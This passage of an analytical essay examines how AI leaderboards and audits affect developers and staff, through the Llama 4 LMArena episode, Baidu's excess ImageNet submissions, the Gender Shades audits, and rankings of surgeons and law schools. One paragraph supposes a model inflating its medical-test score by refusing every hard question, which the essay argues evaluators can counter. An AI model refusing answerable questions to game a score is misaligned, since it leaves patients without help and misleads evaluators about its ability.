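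LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's match-ups. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons. When LMArena tested the ordinary version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found the ordinary version in 32nd place.

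Meta did not clearly break a rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Meta was at fault for advertising the score without saying that the downloadable model would not match it.

A more serious rumour was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, said this was "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

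*The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) relays a November 2025 report that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, planned to leave and start a company. In an interview with the *Financial Times* on leaving, he said the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. That does not contradict Al-Dahle, since a company can enter a different version in each test without training any of them on the answers.

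LeCun also said that, as a result, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization", the group responsible for Llama 4. The Decoder, which quotes the interview, mentions a wave of departures.

The reorganisation is well documented. In 2025 Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs, bought 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI for roughly $14 billion to $15 billion, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new group (Particle.news, *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*). But the claim that the benchmark affair caused the reorganisation comes from LeCun. As chief AI scientist, he was well placed to hear what Zuckerberg thought, though he had also disagreed with Meta's emphasis on language models and was leaving after the company had made Wang his superior.

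Llama 4 had also disappointed many of the people who tried it. Meta would have had reason to change its AI leadership even if it had entered the ordinary version on LMArena and accepted a low rank. The discovery that it had entered a different version probably made things worse, because managers then had to deal with a loss of trust as well as a weak model. Most of the people in the sidelined group presumably had no say in which version was entered, but they seem to have shared the consequences with those who did.

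### Baidu and Ren Wu

The clearest link between a public test and someone losing a job dates from 2015. ImageNet, the image-recognition contest, ran a server that scored entries on its hidden test images and allowed each team two submissions a week. On 19 May, ImageNet (2015) announced that "one group" had got round the limit, and two weeks later it identified the group as Baidu, the Chinese search company.

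The organisers had found that the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The total was about four times the roughly 47 submissions that the limit allowed for that period. ImageNet told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it to stay out of the contest for 12 months.

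The extra submissions could have helped in two ways: the team could pick the luckiest of many similar versions, and it could use the test scores to decide what to work on next. The first effect can be estimated. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58 per cent, just ahead of Google's 4.82. On ImageNet's 100,000 test images, the standard error of such a score is

√(0.046 × 0.954 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00066,

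or 0.066 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good versions would be about 2.75 standard errors better than average, which is 0.18 points. Baidu's lead was 0.24. The real gain from luck would have been smaller, because similar versions make mostly the same mistakes and so don't get 200 separate chances. Picking the luckiest version therefore can't account for the whole lead, but the second effect has no such limit, and nobody could know how large it was.

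Ren Wu, who led the five-member team, apologised for the mistake in a message that ImageNet published with its findings. Baidu first called the extra submissions an "honest mistake", according to the South China Morning Post. On 11 June it announced that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that it had dismissed the person under a policy of "zero tolerance". Baidu did not name Wu, but VentureBeat confirmed the same day that he was the person dismissed. Wu then denied breaking any rules and called the cheating allegation baseless.

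Baidu itself gave the reason for the dismissal, but whether the dismissal was fair is harder to say, because the finding against Wu came from an employer that needed to repair its own reputation. *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) argued that ImageNet should analyse its complete record of the submissions to test Wu's explanation. This seems right, since a record of small changes to one model would look different from an attempt to extract the answers. The organisers said they could not help any team interpret its results without losing their neutrality, but they could have avoided that problem by giving the record to someone with no connection to either side.

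Baidu chose not to name Wu, but this gave Wu almost no protection because the team was small and its leader had already signed an apology. Wu continued to work in AI and later founded a company, NovuMind.

Wu lost a job over an alleged breach of rules, which is different from losing one because a model ranked tenth. Neither the Baidu case nor the Llama 4 case shows how often people lose jobs over a poor score alone.

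### Named and unnamed face-analysis companies

There is better evidence on whether publicity makes companies improve their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products did worst on women with darker skin, and the audit named the companies.

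Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows how often each product misclassified darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error in first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
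| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions by then. Their error rates across all the photographs had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, to between 0.5 and 4.4 per cent. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates of 8.7 and 6.6 per cent.

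The study does not prove that naming caused the difference. Without earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, we cannot tell whether they had improved over the same months. Buolamwini and Gebru had not picked the companies at random, and there were only five. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so some of their gain may have been specific to that test. Still, Amazon's error rate in August 2018 was close to IBM's and Megvii's before the publicity, which makes it less likely that the whole industry was improving as fast as the named companies.

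This evidence applies to AI better than evidence from hospitals or schools because it concerns commercial AI products. It applies best to findings that identify a specific, fixable fault. An engineer who reads that a product fails on a third of darker-skinned women knows what data to collect, but learning that a chatbot is in 14th place doesn't show an engineer what to change, and it may be easier to make the answers longer. The study measured how the companies changed their products, but not what happened to their sales or staff.

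### Surgeons and law schools

Publicity can also make people avoid hard cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery under each surgeon or at each hospital. Officials adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often spot risks that the adjustment misses.

*Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite, compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients in other states, before and after the report cards began. Surgeons could reduce deaths after surgery by turning away the sickest patients, without reducing deaths among all heart-attack patients. The study therefore followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, including those who never had an operation.

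Dranove and colleagues found that report cards led surgeons to shift bypass operations towards healthier patients. Sick patients were better matched to suitable hospitals, but spending rose and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

An AI model can't turn away a question in a fixed test, so the effect only partly applies. The risk returns if the evaluator scores only the questions the model answers. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard medical questions, and a model gets 95 per cent of the easy ones right and 60 per cent of the hard ones. It scores 77.5 per cent if it answers everything and 95 per cent if it refuses every hard question, though patients with difficult problems would get no help. The evaluator can prevent this by counting a refusal as a wrong answer wherever a safe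 answer exists. The evaluator has less control over a developer that declines the whole evaluation because it expects to do badly.

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found broader adaptation in American law schools. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they interviewed deans, teachers and other staff about the yearly *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Schools had moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, because those scores counted towards their rank. Some put students with lower scores into part-time courses, which the rankings did not count. Others gave their unemployed graduates temporary work to raise the employment figures.

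The rankings could also be self-fulfilling. A school that fell a few places, perhaps by chance, attracted weaker applicants the next year and might then deserve its lower place. Part of the score came from reputation surveys, and the people answering them had seen the earlier rankings.

AI developers do some of the same things. Training a model on Arena conversations to win votes there, the tactic that Singh and colleagues tested, is like a school spending its money on whatever the magazine counts. AI rankings could plausibly be self-fulfilling too, since a popular model brings in revenue and conversations that help to train the next one. But law schools had one dominant annual ranking. AI developers have dozens, and new models can change the order within weeks, so a low place may do less lasting damage. Espeland and Sauder's interviews show how schools reacted but not how large the effects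 were, and nobody has measured how large they are for AI developers.

### What happens to the people who build models

No published study seems to have measured how leaderboard results affect the hiring, pay or dismissal of the people who build models. The effects on customer adoption and developers' fundraising are also largely unmeasured. The evidence consists of a handful of cases, which are a poor sample because reporters write about a researcher who gets fired but not about one who keeps the same job after a mediocre score.

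Good results probably help careers at least as often as bad ones harm them. A contest winner gets public proof of skill that an unknown programmer could not easily get another way, which is one reason people enter. Someone whose employer's model ranks badly has no personal record, good or bad, unless colleagues outside the company know who did which part of the work.

Public contests offer a way to measure how rank affects people's careers. In the 2025 ARC Prize, fourth and fifth place were less than one task apart, so chance largely decided who finished higher. Researchers could collect many such pairs in which one person just won a prize and the other just missed it, then compare their jobs and pay a year later. Suppose half the people who just missed a prize found a better job within a year, and winning raised that to 60 per cent. A study would need about 385 people in each group to have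 an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A single contest is much too small for this, but Kaggle has run enough contests that the data may already exist.

Researchers could study how rankings affect customers by looking at what happens after a correction. When Arena recalculates a model's score, the model may move several places even though it has not changed. If its paid use then rose or fell compared with similar models, the ranking would be the most likely cause. Researchers would need developers and cloud companies to share their usage figures.

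### Limiting unfair harm

Publishing an accurate low score is fair to a company, even if the company loses customers over it. Harm is unfair when readers blame a company for something the result does not show, or when people suffer for a decision they did not make.

Evaluators can prevent some of this by publishing the reason along with the result. Readers of a list of eliminated teams could easily assume that Naver had built one of the worst models, when it had failed on originality. A contest should mark such a team as ineligible and still publish its scores. It should also define what counts as original before teams spend months training, and check a list of components at the start. Naver would then have had time to replace its encoders.

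Publishing the component scores behind a total also helps. The Korean ministry should have published its full table on 18 August without waiting for Motif to ask. Since differences of less than a point decided the order of the three remaining teams, the ministry could also have said which were too small to matter.

Accusations of cheating or copying need checking before they become public, and ImageNet did this fairly well. It contacted the researchers before its first notice, withheld Baidu's name while it was investigating, and published dates and numbers when it named the company. Ko, an industry competitor, accused Upstage in a public post, and the training records were examined only afterwards. An evaluator who receives such a claim could ask for the records privately and set a short deadline. If the developer refused, the evaluator could report the refusal.

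Retests would limit how long a low score can do damage. Raji and Buolamwini's second audit publicly credited Microsoft and Megvii with fixing what the first had found, while the first result stayed on record. An evaluator could promise one retest within, say, six months and list both test dates in the table. Every developer should get this offer, whether or not it asks.

Evaluators have much less influence over what happens inside a company. They can't stop a chief executive from sidelining a team, but they can make it harder to blame the wrong people. They can state which version they tested, who supplied it and which settings they used, and tell the developer which kinds of task the model failed. An engineer could then point out that the model failed because of the software it ran on, or that the advertised version was not the one the team released. Evaluators can do all this and still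 publish the score. This information would also help customers who want to know whether the fault affects them.
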